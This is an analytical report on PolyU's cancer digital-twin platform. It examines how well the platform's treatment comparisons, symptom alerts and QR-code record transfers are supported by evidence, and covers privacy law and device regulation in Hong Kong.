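Continuous updating makes the problem harder. A scan taken six weeks into treatment partly reflects the drug's effect, so if researchers compare only patients whose tumours shrank by the same amount, they remove much of the benefit they are trying to measure. Doctors also switch drugs when a scan looks bad, so the patients who receive the second drug are those for whom the first one failed. Statisticians have methods for analysing such sequences of decisions, but they need a record of what the doctor knew at every switch.

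### Learning effects from patient data

In the simplest data-driven design, developers train one model on patients who received immunotherapy and another on patients who received chemotherapy. For a new patient, the software runs both and subtracts one prediction from the other. The difference is less certain than either prediction. If each prediction is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about 14. With an error that large, the software would not reliably detect patient A's 5-point gain, although it might still detect patient B's.

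Such a system is hard to check because its most important predictions concern treatments the patients did not receive. *From real-world data (RWD) to digital twins* summarises work by Flatiron, a US company that collects cancer records. Researchers used a language model to extract data from the records, then trained four models to predict outcomes under different treatments. All four models' predictions agreed well with the observed outcomes. But those outcomes show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so two models could match them equally well and still make opposite predictions about whether another treatment would have worked better.

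Some developers instead check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to choose the treatment the software would have recommended. The ASCO Post's *Scientists develop a digital twin model to predict cancer treatment responses* describes such a comparison using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Patients who had received the recommended treatments responded better and lived longer than those on other standard therapies, and the probability of seeing such gaps by chance was below 1 in 10,000. This is strong evidence against chance but not against confounding. If the software tends to recommend drugs that doctors reserve for fitter patients, the same gaps would appear even if the recommended treatments worked no better than the others.

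A blinded test on a randomised trial gives much better evidence, and the British company Concr has passed an early version of one. Its FarrSight platform models each patient's tumour from genomic and clinical data, drawing on information about more than 190,000 patients and 17,600 compounds. According to Cambridge Enterprise's *Independent test shows Concr's 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026), researchers in Toronto had Concr predict outcomes for the PASS-01 trial without seeing how the patients fared. The trial randomly assigned people with metastatic pancreatic cancer to one of two standard chemotherapy regimens. The researchers could assess 115 of its 160 patients.

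FarrSight predicted with an AUC of 0.74 whether chemotherapy would control the disease. Tumours shrank or remained stable in 76% of the patients it predicted would do well and in 48% of the others. Like ViGNet's 82.55%, these figures measure how well a model predicts response, so they do not show which regimen a patient should have.

Another result from the same test does bear on that choice. Patients had been randomly assigned to one of two regimens, and those who got the one FarrSight favoured for them had a 26% lower risk of death than those who got the other. Because the assignment was random, the doctors' judgement cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap is very uncertain, though. Even if all 115 patients had died by the time of the analysis, which would give the most precise estimate, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a 49% lower risk to a 7% higher one. Cambridge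 Enterprise, whose venture arm has invested in Concr, calls the result "an early sign" and does not say how often the software favoured each regimen. If it nearly always favoured the same one, the test mostly compared the two regimens and revealed little about personal recommendations.

### Equations for tumour and immune cells

Mechanistic models approach the missing outcome from a different direction. Instead of looking for similar patients who had the other treatment, modellers write down how a tumour grows and how each drug interferes, then run the equations once for each option. A very simple version is:

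dT/dt = rT − kT

Suppose that tumour cells multiply at a rate r and immune cells kill them at a rate k, and that chemotherapy halves r while a checkpoint inhibitor triples k. In one patient, r is 0.02 per day and k is 0.01 per day because many T cells have entered the tumour. Chemotherapy lowers r to 0.01, which equals k, so the tumour stays the same size. The checkpoint inhibitor raises k to 0.03, so the tumour shrinks by 1% a day and after 100 days is at 37% of its original size.

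In another patient r is the same, but few T cells have reached the tumour, so k is only 0.001. The checkpoint inhibitor triples k to just 0.003, and after 100 days the tumour is about 5.5 times its original size, compared with about 2.5 times on chemotherapy. The same equation therefore predicts that immunotherapy will work better for the first patient and chemotherapy for the second, which is the kind of comparison PolyU advertises.

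A simulated comparison of treatments depends on the drug effects assumed in the model. One simulation built to help design immunotherapy trials follows each simulated patient for about 800 days from the first cancer cell, and includes the activation of T cells in the lymph nodes and their movement to the tumour. A checkpoint inhibitor speeds up the killing of cancer cells and chemotherapy slows their growth, much as in the equation above. When the modellers made killing seven times as fast, survival in the simulation matched survival in real melanoma trials. They had set the drug's strength themselves, so the match shows only that the model can reproduce a known effect, not that it can predict an unknown one. For simplicity, they also counted trial patients on dacarbazine, an older chemotherapy, as untreated, because only about 15% of patients respond to it.

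A larger model of this type simulates the treatment of NSCLC with durvalumab, a checkpoint inhibitor that blocks PD-L1. Its developers generated many plausible patients by varying the model's settings, then kept a selection whose mix of immune cells resembled that in real tumour samples, including the ratio of killer T cells to regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune response. Of these simulated patients, 18.6% responded (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 24.2%). The response rate was 20.6% when patients were selected to resemble squamous cell carcinoma and 16.5% when they were selected to resemble adenocarcinoma, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there is little reason to think the two types differ.

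The developers also compared drug levels in the blood of 629 simulated patients with measurements from two clinical studies. After the first dose, the median peak was 236 micrograms per millilitre in the model and 222 and 204 in the studies. The model was less accurate after repeated doses. The median lowest level between doses was 209 in the model and 162 and 165 in the studies, so the simulated patients had over a quarter more drug in their blood at that point than real patients did.

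All these checks concern groups of patients. To turn the model into a digital twin, a hospital would have to find the settings that fit one patient. Laboratories do not routinely measure some of these, such as the number of different T cell families that recognise the tumour. The hospital would also need equally well-tested equations for chemotherapy before it could compare chemotherapy with the treatment already in the model.

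Models like this are useful for producing ideas. MLO's *Computational tool developed to predict immunotherapy outcomes* describes a study in which researchers simulated pembrolizumab in 1,635 virtual patients with metastatic triple-negative breast cancer, then used machine learning to look for biomarkers that separated responders from non-responders. Any biomarker they found reflects the biology they had written into the equations, so researchers still have to confirm it in real patients.

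### Rules for signals inside a cancer cell

Rule-based models are simpler than models built from equations and easier to inspect. In a Boolean network, the most basic form, every gene or protein is either on or off, and a rule sets its state from the states of others. A mutation locks one of them permanently on or off, and a drug locks another. To compare treatments, the software applies each drug to the same network and checks whether the simulated cell ends up dividing or dying.

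A hypothetical network for olaparib could have two rules. The cell repairs its DNA if either BRCA or PARP, the protein that olaparib blocks, is working. It dies if chemotherapy damages its DNA and it cannot repair the damage. Under these rules, adding olaparib to chemotherapy kills the cell only if BRCA is broken. This matches the lack of benefit in PARTNER patients without inherited mutations. But the rules also predict that olaparib should clear more of the mutation carriers' tumours before surgery, which did not happen in the trial. The carriers' better survival must involve something that the two rules leave out.

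Published networks contain far more genes, and each patient gets a separate version. *Precision Therapeutics in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2026) built 41 individual Boolean networks from patients' gene expression and then searched for drug targets by computer. According to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's *Cancer Digital Twins*, Jasmin Fisher's group at University College London models signalling pathways, the chains of proteins that pass instructions through a cell.

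In October 2026 Fisher's group reported a direct test of its models against trial results. Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026) describes the work, although its headline is wrong about the cancer, which is triple-negative breast cancer. The team used genetic data from 31 PARTNER patients to build a twin of each tumour. It ran every twin with chemotherapy alone, with chemotherapy plus olaparib and with no treatment, then compared the results with the trial outcomes. The models correctly predicted whether treatment would work in 74% of cases, or about 23 of the 31.

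Thirteen of the 31 patients did not respond fully, so a program that predicted a full response for everyone would have been right for the other 18, or 58%. The models were right 74% of the time, but with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%, so they may be no better than predicting a full response for everyone.

The test also checks only half of each comparison. The outcome of a patient who had chemotherapy alone can confirm or refute her twin's result for that treatment, but nobody knows how olaparib would have affected her, and no PARTNER patient went untreated. Because the trial was randomised, researchers could in principle group patients by how much their twins predicted they would benefit from olaparib, then compare the trial arms within each group. Thirty-one patients are too few for that, but PARTNER enrolled hundreds.

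For 12 of the 13 patients without a full response, the twins suggested at least one additional targeted drug, and for ten of them the models predicted that no invasive cancer would be left. None of these women received the suggested drug as part of the study, so it doesn't show whether the drugs would have worked for them. The rules let a doctor trace why the software proposed a drug and reject a step that looks biologically wrong. Fisher expects doctors to turn down some proposals, for example because the drugs are too toxic, but says the twins may still lead them to an option they would otherwise have missed.

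### Fitting a model to one patient's own responses

Once a patient has started treatment, a model can also learn from how their tumour has reacted so far. Christenson and colleagues did this with the breast cancer twins they fitted to MRI scans. After estimating how strongly the drugs were killing each patient's tumour, they used optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, to search for a better chemotherapy schedule. The scans could show whether the forecast was right for the schedule each patient received, but not whether another schedule would have worked better.

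Researchers at the National University of Singapore's Yong Loo Lin School of Medicine went further and used a model to guide real treatment in a trial. Medical Xpress reported the trial in *AI 'digital twin' platform personalizes cancer treatment dosing in research trial* (24 April 2025). The platform, CURATE.AI, relates the doses one patient has received to that patient's own measurements, such as the level of a tumour marker in the blood, and recommends the next dose from the resulting curve. It doesn't need a large database of other patients.

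Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's marker falls by 10% after a dose of 800 mg, by 25% after 1,000 mg and by 20% after 1,200 mg. A parabola through these points peaks at 1,050 mg, so that would be the next dose. If the marker then changes by a different amount than the curve predicts, the software redraws the curve.

This design gets closer than any other to observing the same patient under several options, because the patient tries them one after another. It works when a dose acts quickly and has an effect that wears off and can be measured with a blood test. Even then, the tumour may become resistant between doses, and the resulting change would look like an effect of the dose on the curve. The approach suits adjusting a treatment much better than choosing one. A checkpoint inhibitor can act on the immune system for months after the last infusion, so a patient cannot try immunotherapy,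 return to the starting point and try chemotherapy. The Singapore trial was also small and had no comparison group, so it could show that doctors were able to use the recommendations but not that patients lived longer because of them.

### Which approach PolyU's work supports

PolyU's published work uses models that learn from patient data, but it covers only part of what is needed to compare treatments. ViGNet predicts response only to immunotherapy, so in the treatment effect formula it estimates at most the average of Y(1), the outcome with that treatment. In its announcement, PolyU names no model to estimate Y(0) for chemotherapy, targeted drugs or radiotherapy. It also mentions no equations for tumour growth, no rules for cell signalling and no trial in which software adjusted a patient's dose.

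Chan has, however, published work on the confounding problem. In *Synergistic markers based on inter-covariate association estimate treatment option with lower propensity*, Chan and Sihoe point out that propensity scores can be unreliable when a dataset is small or has far more patients on one treatment than on the other.

To solve this, they studied 186 patients who had surgery for early NSCLC and looked for pairs of genes whose activity levels were more closely related in patients who had further treatment after surgery than in those who did not. They combined six of these genes into two "synergistic markers" and trained a classifier to estimate from the markers whether a patient had received the further treatment. In 20 patients held back for testing, the AUC was 0.78. Even if half of the 20 had received the treatment, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.99.

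Chan and Sihoe propose using this estimate in place of the actual treatment in a model of patients' outcomes. The estimate is calculated entirely from the six genes, so it contains no information about what a patient received beyond what those genes already provide, even though it is less tied to individual genes than the doctors' actual choices were. If it were linked to longer survival, the genes themselves could be the reason. The paper does not test this step, because it analyses which treatment patients had, not their outcomes.

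PolyU says the algorithm behind these markers also produces "decision curve visualisations". A decision curve shows whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one, depending on how harmful unnecessary treatment and missed treatment are judged to be. It is a sensible tool, but it takes the predictions as given, so it does not correct a biased comparison between treatments.

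The easiest way for the platform to compare treatments would be to show a patient's ViGNet score next to the average response to chemotherapy in past studies, which requires no new model. PolyU does not say that the platform does this. Such a comparison can be badly misleading. In a population with equal numbers of patients like A and B, 30% respond to chemotherapy. The comparison would suggest that immunotherapy raises patient A's chance of response by 30 percentage points and does not change patient B's, when the true gains are 5 and 25 points.

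## How the patient app raises alerts and moves records

The PolyU app collects symptoms daily so the system can alert staff when something looks abnormal. PolyU has not published the questions patients answer, the thresholds for an alert or who receives one. Other teams have tested similar alerts in large randomised trials, so this part of the system has more outside evidence than the treatment comparisons.

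Hong Kong patients can already use the government's eHealth App to track their health and records. The app shows medication, laboratory and radiology reports, puts a patient's history on a timeline and includes daily measurements such as blood pressure, according to the Health Bureau's *New interface of eHealth App and publicity campaign launched*. Since March 2026 patients have also been able to view their scans. The Health Bureau does not mention a symptom diary that alerts a cancer team, so the alerts are probably the PolyU app's main addition.

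### From a symptom to a phone call

Software can compare a patient's answers over time only if the questions stay the same. Many cancer trials use PRO-CTCAE, the US National Cancer Institute's standard set of questions about side effects. Depending on the symptom, patients use a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how often it occurs, how severe it is or how much it interferes with daily life. The weekly survey in PRO-TECT, a large US trial, covered nine symptoms, as well as falls and how active the patient was, according to *Abstract 2030O*.

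The software then compares the score with a threshold, which can be a set level or a set rise. Suppose it alerts staff when a score reaches 3 ("severe") or rises by 2 points within a week. A patient whose breathlessness rises from 0 to 2 in a week triggers the second rule, although moderate breathlessness alone might not worry anyone. A patient with long-standing lung disease who reports a 3 every day triggers the first rule each time, although nothing has changed. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* used PRO-TECT patients' answers at the start and after three months to study how large a rise matters.

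Biomarkers need different thresholds. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who has 20 unrelated tests therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one abnormal result. Chemotherapy also pushes many patients' blood counts out of the normal range for days at a time. Comparing a result with the patient's own earlier results makes more sense than flagging every abnormal value.

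*Providers' perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* describes the alert procedure in PRO B, a trial of 924 patients with advanced breast cancer. Patients in the alert group received a weekly questionnaire on their smartphones. If a patient's answers worsened, the software emailed their cancer centre, where staff had instructions to phone the patient within 48 hours and record the outcome.

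The call matters because the same symptom can have very different causes. In a patient on a checkpoint inhibitor, a new cough could come from a cold, a growing tumour or lung inflammation caused by the drug. A nurse can ask about fever and breathlessness and arrange a scan if the answers are worrying. A patient with badly inflamed lungs can't wait 48 hours, so an app also has to tell patients which symptoms need emergency care, especially at night when nobody may be reading the alerts.

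Missing entries are also hard to interpret, because a patient who stops logging may feel well and have lost interest, or may be too ill to use the app. PRO-TECT patients completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys, but the PolyU app uses daily entries, which patients may not keep up for months.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 1,000 patients use the app and 10 of them deteriorate on a given day. An alert with 90% sensitivity would flag 9 of the 10. With 95% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people, so only about 15% of the alerts would be real. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the alerts would take nearly ten hours of nursing time a day, mostly on patients who had not deteriorated.

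A stricter threshold gives staff fewer alerts to check but misses more patients. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 70%, the software would raise about 17 alerts a day, of which 7 would be real, and would miss three deteriorating patients instead of one. The more sensitive setting is not necessarily safer, because staff can tire of false alarms and start to ignore alerts.

Daily entries make false alarms more frequent. At a specificity of 95%, a stable patient has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and, if the days are independent, a 79% chance of at least one in a month. Developers could require two abnormal days in a row before the software alerts anyone. That would remove many false alarms but delay real ones by a day, and it would not help much with false alarms caused by a week-long cold.

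Combining data could help more. In the first example, an alert means a 15% chance that the patient is deteriorating. If a blood test with the same sensitivity and specificity is also abnormal, and its errors are unrelated to those of the symptom alert, the chance rises to 77% by Bayes' rule. This is a good argument for PolyU's plan to monitor symptoms and biomarkers together. But most outpatients do not have daily blood tests, so a blood result will often be missing or old.

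### What the trials found

Ethan Basch and colleagues ran an early and influential trial of symptom alerts at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Between 2007 and 2011, they enrolled 766 patients who were starting chemotherapy for metastatic solid tumours and randomly assigned them to usual care or to an online questionnaire about 12 common symptoms. A severe or worsening symptom triggered an email to the patient's nurse, and the oncologist received a summary at each visit. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) report in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* that nurses acted on 77% of the alerts, for example by giving advice by phone or referring the patient.

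Quality of life improved for 34% of the patients who reported symptoms online and 18% of those who had usual care, according to *Remote Oncology Care*. Emergency departments were visited by 34% of the online group and 41% of the usual-care group.

The result that attracted the most attention was median survival, which was 31.2 months in the online group and 26.0 months with usual care. The risk of death at any given time was 17% lower in the online group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). One possible reason is that these patients stayed on chemotherapy longer, for an average of 8.2 months instead of 6.3. But the trial took place at a single specialist hospital, and the researchers decided on the survival analysis after they had designed the trial, though before they analysed the data.

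PRO-TECT tested the idea in ordinary cancer care by randomly assigning 52 US practices, rather than individual patients, to weekly surveys with alerts or to usual care. Assigning whole practices avoids the risk that nurses who get used to alerts will also watch their usual-care patients more closely. Patients could be on chemotherapy, targeted drugs or immunotherapy, which makes PRO-TECT more relevant than the New York trial to the patients PolyU has in mind.

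The survival benefit did not reappear in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025), which reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.17) among 1,191 patients. The New York estimate is right at the edge of that interval. A small effect on survival is still possible, but one as large as the first trial found looks unlikely in community practices.

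Patients did benefit in other ways. Those who reported their symptoms averaged 1.02 emergency visits over 12 months, compared with 1.30 under usual care. Their physical function deteriorated after a median of 12.6 months instead of 8.5, and their quality of life after 15.6 months instead of 12.2. Patients knew whether they were in the survey group, which may have affected their answers about how they felt but is less likely to explain the drop in emergency visits. Basch and colleagues recommend making symptom monitoring a standard part of cancer care.

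Results across the field are less consistent. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* reviewed 14 papers that measured the effect on symptoms, and seven of them found an improvement after about six months or six cycles of chemotherapy. One trial found that patients felt physically better than the comparison group at 6 and 12 weeks but no different at 18 weeks.

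A team at the University of Hong Kong has tested an app called Support+ in local hospitals. Healthcare Today's *Hong Kong* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,214 terminally ill cancer patients from six hospitals, who had all stopped taking cancer drugs. Patients or their families answered a weekly questionnaire, and the app responded with advice on managing symptoms at home. Over 18 weeks, 17.2% of the app group had an unplanned hospital admission, compared with 28.5% of the others. This is a large effect, equal to about one fewer patient admitted for every nine who used the app. The trial also shows that patients and families in Hong Kong will use a symptom app, although patients still on treatment have different problems.

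In both of Basch's trials, a severe or worsening symptom was enough to trigger an alert, and neither trial used a digital twin. The trials are therefore good evidence for a symptom diary that alerts a nurse. To show that its patient model improves on this, PolyU would have to compare the model's alerts with alerts from simple rules in the same patients.

### What fits in a QR code

PolyU says that an "encrypted Deep Feature QR code" lets patients transfer medical data securely between clinics, hospitals and devices. "Deep feature" is another term for an embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces. An earlier account by PolyU (2026), written after the university exhibited the system at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March, does not mention the code.

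The largest standard QR code, a grid of 177 by 177 squares, holds 2,953 bytes with the least error correction and 1,273 bytes with the most. Error correction is spare data that allows a scanner to read a smudged or partly covered code. A computer usually stores each number in an embedding as 4 bytes, so an embedding of 512 numbers takes up 2,048 bytes. With the least error correction, the largest code can hold that and the few dozen bytes that encryption adds.

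| Content | Size | Largest QR codes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 512 numbers | 2,048 bytes | 1 |
| Embedding of 1,024 numbers | 4,096 bytes | 2 |
| Gene expression profile with 20,000 values | 80,000 bytes | 28 |
| Embeddings of all 4,600 patches on a slide | 9.4 million bytes | About 3,200 |
| Uncompressed slide scan of 4.8 billion pixels | 14.4 billion bytes | About 4.9 million |

A phone can also show a series of codes to a camera. At ten codes a second, the gene profile would take about three seconds and the slide scan more than five days. Compression would shorten the transfer a great deal, but not enough to make the method practical for slides.

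Written records are much smaller than images. In *A Novel QR Code–Based Solution for Secure Electronic Health Record Transfer*, Li, Jin and colleagues compressed and encrypted patients' records before putting them into QR codes. Their best method shrank the records to about a seventh of their original size, and 84.7% of patients needed only one code, which took an average of 3.1 seconds to scan. So a hospital can move a useful text summary by QR code without embedding.

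### Two ways the code could work

If PolyU's code carries an embedding, the sending hospital's software would turn the patient's data into a list of numbers, encrypt it and draw it as a code. The receiving clinic would scan the code, decrypt the numbers and pass them to its own copy of the model. This could work without an internet connection and would not need a central database that hackers could attack. But the data would be out of date as soon as the patient had a new test, and the patient couldn't withdraw a code that someone had already copied.

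Alternatively, the code could carry a link to data on a server, a key that unlocks the data, or both. The code stays small even when the files are large, so a doctor could open the actual scan. The server can also record who opened the file, replace old results and cancel the link. But the hospital needs a working connection and has to protect the server.

Published designs of this type differ in what the QR code holds. In the European Patent Office patent application *Secure Delivery of Patient's Image and Consent Data* (2019), the patient's phone makes a QR code containing a user ID and a public key. The code can be shown openly because a public key can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The hospital uses the code to prepare the patient's images, which the phone downloads in encrypted form. In *A partial encryption algorithm for medical images based on quick response code*, Li, Zhang and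 colleagues (2020) place a QR code over the most informative part of a medical image. The code holds encrypted details of the image and the settings for restoring it, and the software hides the covered part elsewhere in the same image.

According to *eHealth App to pilot new functions* (2024), a patient visiting a hospital in Shenzhen shows two QR codes from Hong Kong's eHealth App, one that links to the patient's records and one that contains the password. The Health Bureau's *"Cross-boundary Health Record" function of eHealth extended to all Hong Kong users* adds that the doctor reads the records in a designated web browser and that the system notifies the patient each time an institution opens them.

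PolyU has not said which design it uses. Web searches found no PolyU patent on the code, but an unpublished application may exist, since patent offices usually keep applications secret for the first 18 months. The words "Deep Feature" suggest an embedding. There is weak evidence for a link to stored data on a China International Import Expo exhibitor page, *Advantage Data Vision Limited*, where the Hong Kong company describes an AI platform in words very close to PolyU's and calls it "cloud-based". However, a cloud platform could also print embeddings in its codes.

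### What encryption protects

A stranger who photographs an encrypted code on a patient's phone cannot read it without the key, so the code's safety depends on where the key is stored. If every copy of the app contained the same key, anyone who extracted it could read every patient's code. If a code contained an unprotected link, anyone who photographed it could open the file until the link expired.

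Encryption protects the data only until the receiving clinic decrypts them. After that, they are only as safe as the clinic's computers. Encryption also doesn't show who made the code. To show that, the sending hospital has to add a digital signature, a short string that only it can produce and anyone can check. Without a signature, a mistaken or malicious code could load another patient's results into the model.

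An embedding protects patient data only weakly. People can't read its 512 numbers, and the list is far too short for an attacker to rebuild the full scan from it. But the numbers are meant to preserve medically useful information, and other software can extract it. Researchers already estimate gene activity from slide embeddings, so a stolen embedding could reveal facts about a tumour that the patient doesn't know. Someone with access to the encoder can also compute embeddings for many known images and train a second network to reconstruct a rough picture of the original from its embedding.

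Short texts are easier to recover from embeddings than images are, because an embedding can hold nearly all the information in a sentence. Researchers have reconstructed short passages almost word for word from their embeddings. If a code included the embedding of a clinical note, a hospital would have to protect the code as carefully as the note.

### Whether another hospital could read an embedding

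The numbers in an embedding have no meaning outside the encoder that produced them. The 37th number might rise with immune cells in one encoder and with scar tissue in another. Even two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, usually produce incompatible numbers. A receiving hospital would therefore need the same version of PolyU's encoder, or a tested way to convert between versions. By contrast, any hospital with standard software can open a scan stored as a DICOM file.

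If the sending and receiving hospitals use different encoders that both produce 512 numbers, the mismatch could go unnoticed, because the model will still calculate a prediction, though a meaningless one. Each code should therefore include its encoder's name and version, so that the software can reject codes it does not support. PolyU would also have to keep old encoders available after every upgrade, or patients would be left with codes that no clinic can use.

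An embedding is a list of unlabelled numbers, so a doctor who receives only an embedding cannot check the pathologist's diagnosis or look for something the model missed. This would give the doctor a reason to repeat the test. Doctors may do so even when they receive a readable report. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13* (2026), a legislator relays a complaint that a public hospital doctor called a report from outside Hong Kong "incomprehensible" and asked the patient to repeat the test. The government replied that doctors may have good reasons to repeat a test, for example because ultrasound results vary with the operator.

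### eHealth and Hong Kong's privacy law

The Hong Kong government launched eHealth, a territory-wide shared record system, in 2016. 陳 (2026) reports in *醫健通登記人數突破657萬* that more than 6.57 million people, over 87% of the population, have registered and that the system links more than 4,700 healthcare providers. Any new way of moving records in Hong Kong has to offer something eHealth does not.

Private clinics' records are the clearest gap in eHealth. The Health Bureau's *Electronic Health Record Sharing System (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025) states that public providers supplied more than 99% of the roughly 4.5 billion records on eHealth, although private providers made nearly 60% of record lookups. An app to which patients upload their private reports could fill part of this gap, at least for a while. Kennedys' *Electronic Health Record Sharing System in Hong Kong*, a law firm's summary, says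 the government can now require specified providers to deposit certain records and may start doing so around 2027.

eHealth depends on two kinds of consent. Patients give a "joining consent" when they register and a "sharing consent" to each private provider that wants to read their records. Under rules that took effect on 1 December 2025, any provider can add records for a patient who has given the new joining consent, but a private provider still needs the sharing consent to read them. PolyU does not say whether its platform connects to eHealth. If it does, showing a QR code at a clinic would not by itself replace these consents.

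Transfers across the boundary with mainland China need further legal and security arrangements. The Commissioner for the Electronic Health Record can now recognise hospitals outside Hong Kong, and the government plans to sign contracts with them covering the legal basis for sharing data. It is also writing a code of practice on security and incident response. By April 2026, 21,170 people had used the existing function for taking eHealth records to designated institutions outside Hong Kong. A patient could show a PolyU code in Shenzhen as easily as in Hong Kong, but PolyU has not described any data-sharing agreements with hospitals outside Hong Kong.

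The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance applies whether or not the app connects to eHealth. According to the Health Bureau's summary, an organisation must tell people, before or when it collects their data, what it will use the data for and what kinds of organisation may receive it. It may not use the data for a new, unrelated purpose unless the person expressly and voluntarily agrees. An embedding that a hospital can link to a named patient is almost certainly personal data too, even if no human can read it.

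This affects PolyU's plan to use hospital data in drug development and clinical trials. Logging a cough for a nurse to see does not mean a patient has agreed to let a drug company study it. The Ordinance's exemption for research and statistics could cover some of this work if the results do not identify anyone. Explaining this use clearly when patients first install the app would be safer than relying on the exemption later.

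Two data breaches in November 2026 show how a leak can affect a hospital. According to a government notice, *港怡醫院醫健通登記暫吊銷* (2026), Gleneagles Hospital found on 18 November that someone had accessed personal data through its patient app. It told the eHealth authorities on 23 November, and they suspended its registration the same day, although the app had no direct connection to eHealth. The hospital's outside security experts found no evidence that medical records had leaked, and the authorities restored the hospital's connection to eHealth on 30 November, according to *港怡醫院與醫健通連接恢復* (2026).

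The other breach, at Quality HealthCare, exposed names, birth dates, identity card numbers and phone numbers. *暫停卓健醫療與醫健通系統連接* (2026) explains that the provider could neither read nor add eHealth records while it was suspended from 30 November to 3 December. A hospital that offered the PolyU app would run the same risk with more sensitive data, since the app is meant to hold symptoms and medical records as well as contact details. If the app leaked data, the hospital's doctors could lose access to shared records for days, including those of patients who had never installed the app.

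## Funding, regulation and the trials still needed

The PolyU system is still moving from research project to product. PolyU says the money has come from its Micro Fund and Seed Fund and from the GBA Innovation and Entrepreneurship Incubation Programme. The GBA, or Greater Bay Area, covers Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong province. The Hong Kong Science and Technology Park has also conditionally accepted the project into its incubation programme. PolyU does not give the funding amounts or the conditions of acceptance. Funders at this stage usually back an idea before there is evidence that it helps patients.

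In its announcement, PolyU describes the project as entering "a new stage of commercialisation" and mentions data that the system will collect as it is "steadily deployed in clinical settings". It is unclear from this wording whether hospitals already use the system or PolyU only expects them to. PolyU names no partner hospital, registered trial or regulatory approval, but it may have left them out of the announcement, so a hospital considering the system should also check the public trial registers and the Department of Health's list of medical devices.

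The system was a finalist for a Global Mobile Award, in the connected health and wellbeing category, at Mobile World Congress 2026 in Barcelona. The GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, runs both the congress and the awards. The shortlisting may help PolyU find investors and partners, but it is not evidence that the system's predictions are accurate, because award judges do not test software on patients.

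### Chan's company

Chan founded and is a director of Advantage Data Vision Limited, one of four start-ups that PolyU took to London Tech Week in June 2025. PolyU said then that the company had built a cloud-based platform that "accurately predicts" response to cancer immunotherapy. The platform uses "multi-omics" data, which combines several kinds of molecular measurement, such as DNA mutations and gene activity. PolyU also said the platform reduces side effects and speeds up drug trials, but gave no accuracy figure, number of patients or study to support these claims.

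The company is the most likely seller of the PolyU system. The same person leads both, their purposes are similar, and the company's Import Expo page closely resembles PolyU's description of the system. But PolyU does not mention the company in its August 2026 announcement, and it did not mention a virtual patient system when it presented the company in 2025. No public source establishes that the company owns, licenses or sells the system.

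Academics often start companies to develop their research, but a founder usually profits if the product succeeds. This gives hospitals another reason to want tests by researchers with no stake in it.

### Hong Kong's device rules

Hong Kong has no general law on medical devices. Instead, the Department of Health has run a voluntary scheme, the Medical Device Administrative Control System (MDACS), since 2004. Officials from the department describe it in *Shaping a world-class medical device regulatory regime in Hong Kong, China* (Lam, Wong and colleagues, 2025). General devices range from Class I (lowest risk) to Class IV, while devices that examine samples taken from the body have their own scale, from A to D. Manufacturers can apply to list general devices in Class II or above and sample-testing devices in Class B or above. By the end of October 2025, the list included more than 8,300 devices.

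Regulators generally treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and PolyU advertises its system for all three. The treatment comparisons and symptom alerts would therefore almost certainly count as medical device functions, but storing and moving records probably would not. ViGNet might belong on the A to D scale because it works from tissue samples. PolyU does not give a class for either the system or ViGNet.

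MDACS is voluntary, so a private clinic could use the system without a listing, although other laws, such as the one on false trade descriptions, would still apply. However, Lam and colleagues describe a government policy of buying listed devices for the Department of Health and for the Hospital Authority, which runs the public hospitals. A listing would therefore help PolyU sell the system to the public sector.

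Cisema's *Hong Kong Introduces Measures for Priority Approval of Innovative Medical Devices* (2026) reports that applicants have been able to request priority consideration for "innovative medical devices" since 12 June 2026. Cisema, a consultancy that handles such applications for manufacturers, says processing usually takes about 12 weeks after a complete submission. Collecting the clinical evidence is likely to take much longer.

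Use in Hong Kong's public hospitals could also help the system reach mainland China. Under a measure that began in 2021, designated hospitals in the Greater Bay Area can use a device that Hong Kong public hospitals already use, if there is an urgent clinical need and the Guangdong authorities approve. By October 2025, the measure had brought 73 devices to 45 institutions.

The government plans to replace the voluntary scheme. METROHK's *醫療器械規管擬按風險分級* (2026) reports that the Health Bureau will introduce a Medical Devices Bill in 2027, which would require manufacturers to register some devices before selling them, depending on their risk. Its examples include corrective contact lenses and urine test strips. In late 2025, Lam and colleagues expected a legislative proposal in 2026.

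The new regulator has opened without statutory powers over devices, so the voluntary scheme still applies for now. The Centre for Medical Products Regulation held its opening ceremony on 7 December 2026, and modernising device regulation is one of its four priorities, according to *香港藥械監管中心揭牌* (2026). A separate bill, which reached its second reading on 25 November, would give the centre its own legal status. But the government explains in *藥械監管中心條例草案刊憲* (2026) that the bill's provisions on devices depend on the future device law.

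### Changing a model after listing

The Department of Health's guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AI-MD)* (2024), requires manufacturers to keep records of the model's inputs, the source and size of its training and test datasets, how they handled missing data, and test reports that support their performance claims. The department can ask to see these records. An application for ViGNet would therefore have to include much of the information missing from PolyU's announcement, though this information would go to the regulator and not necessarily to the public.

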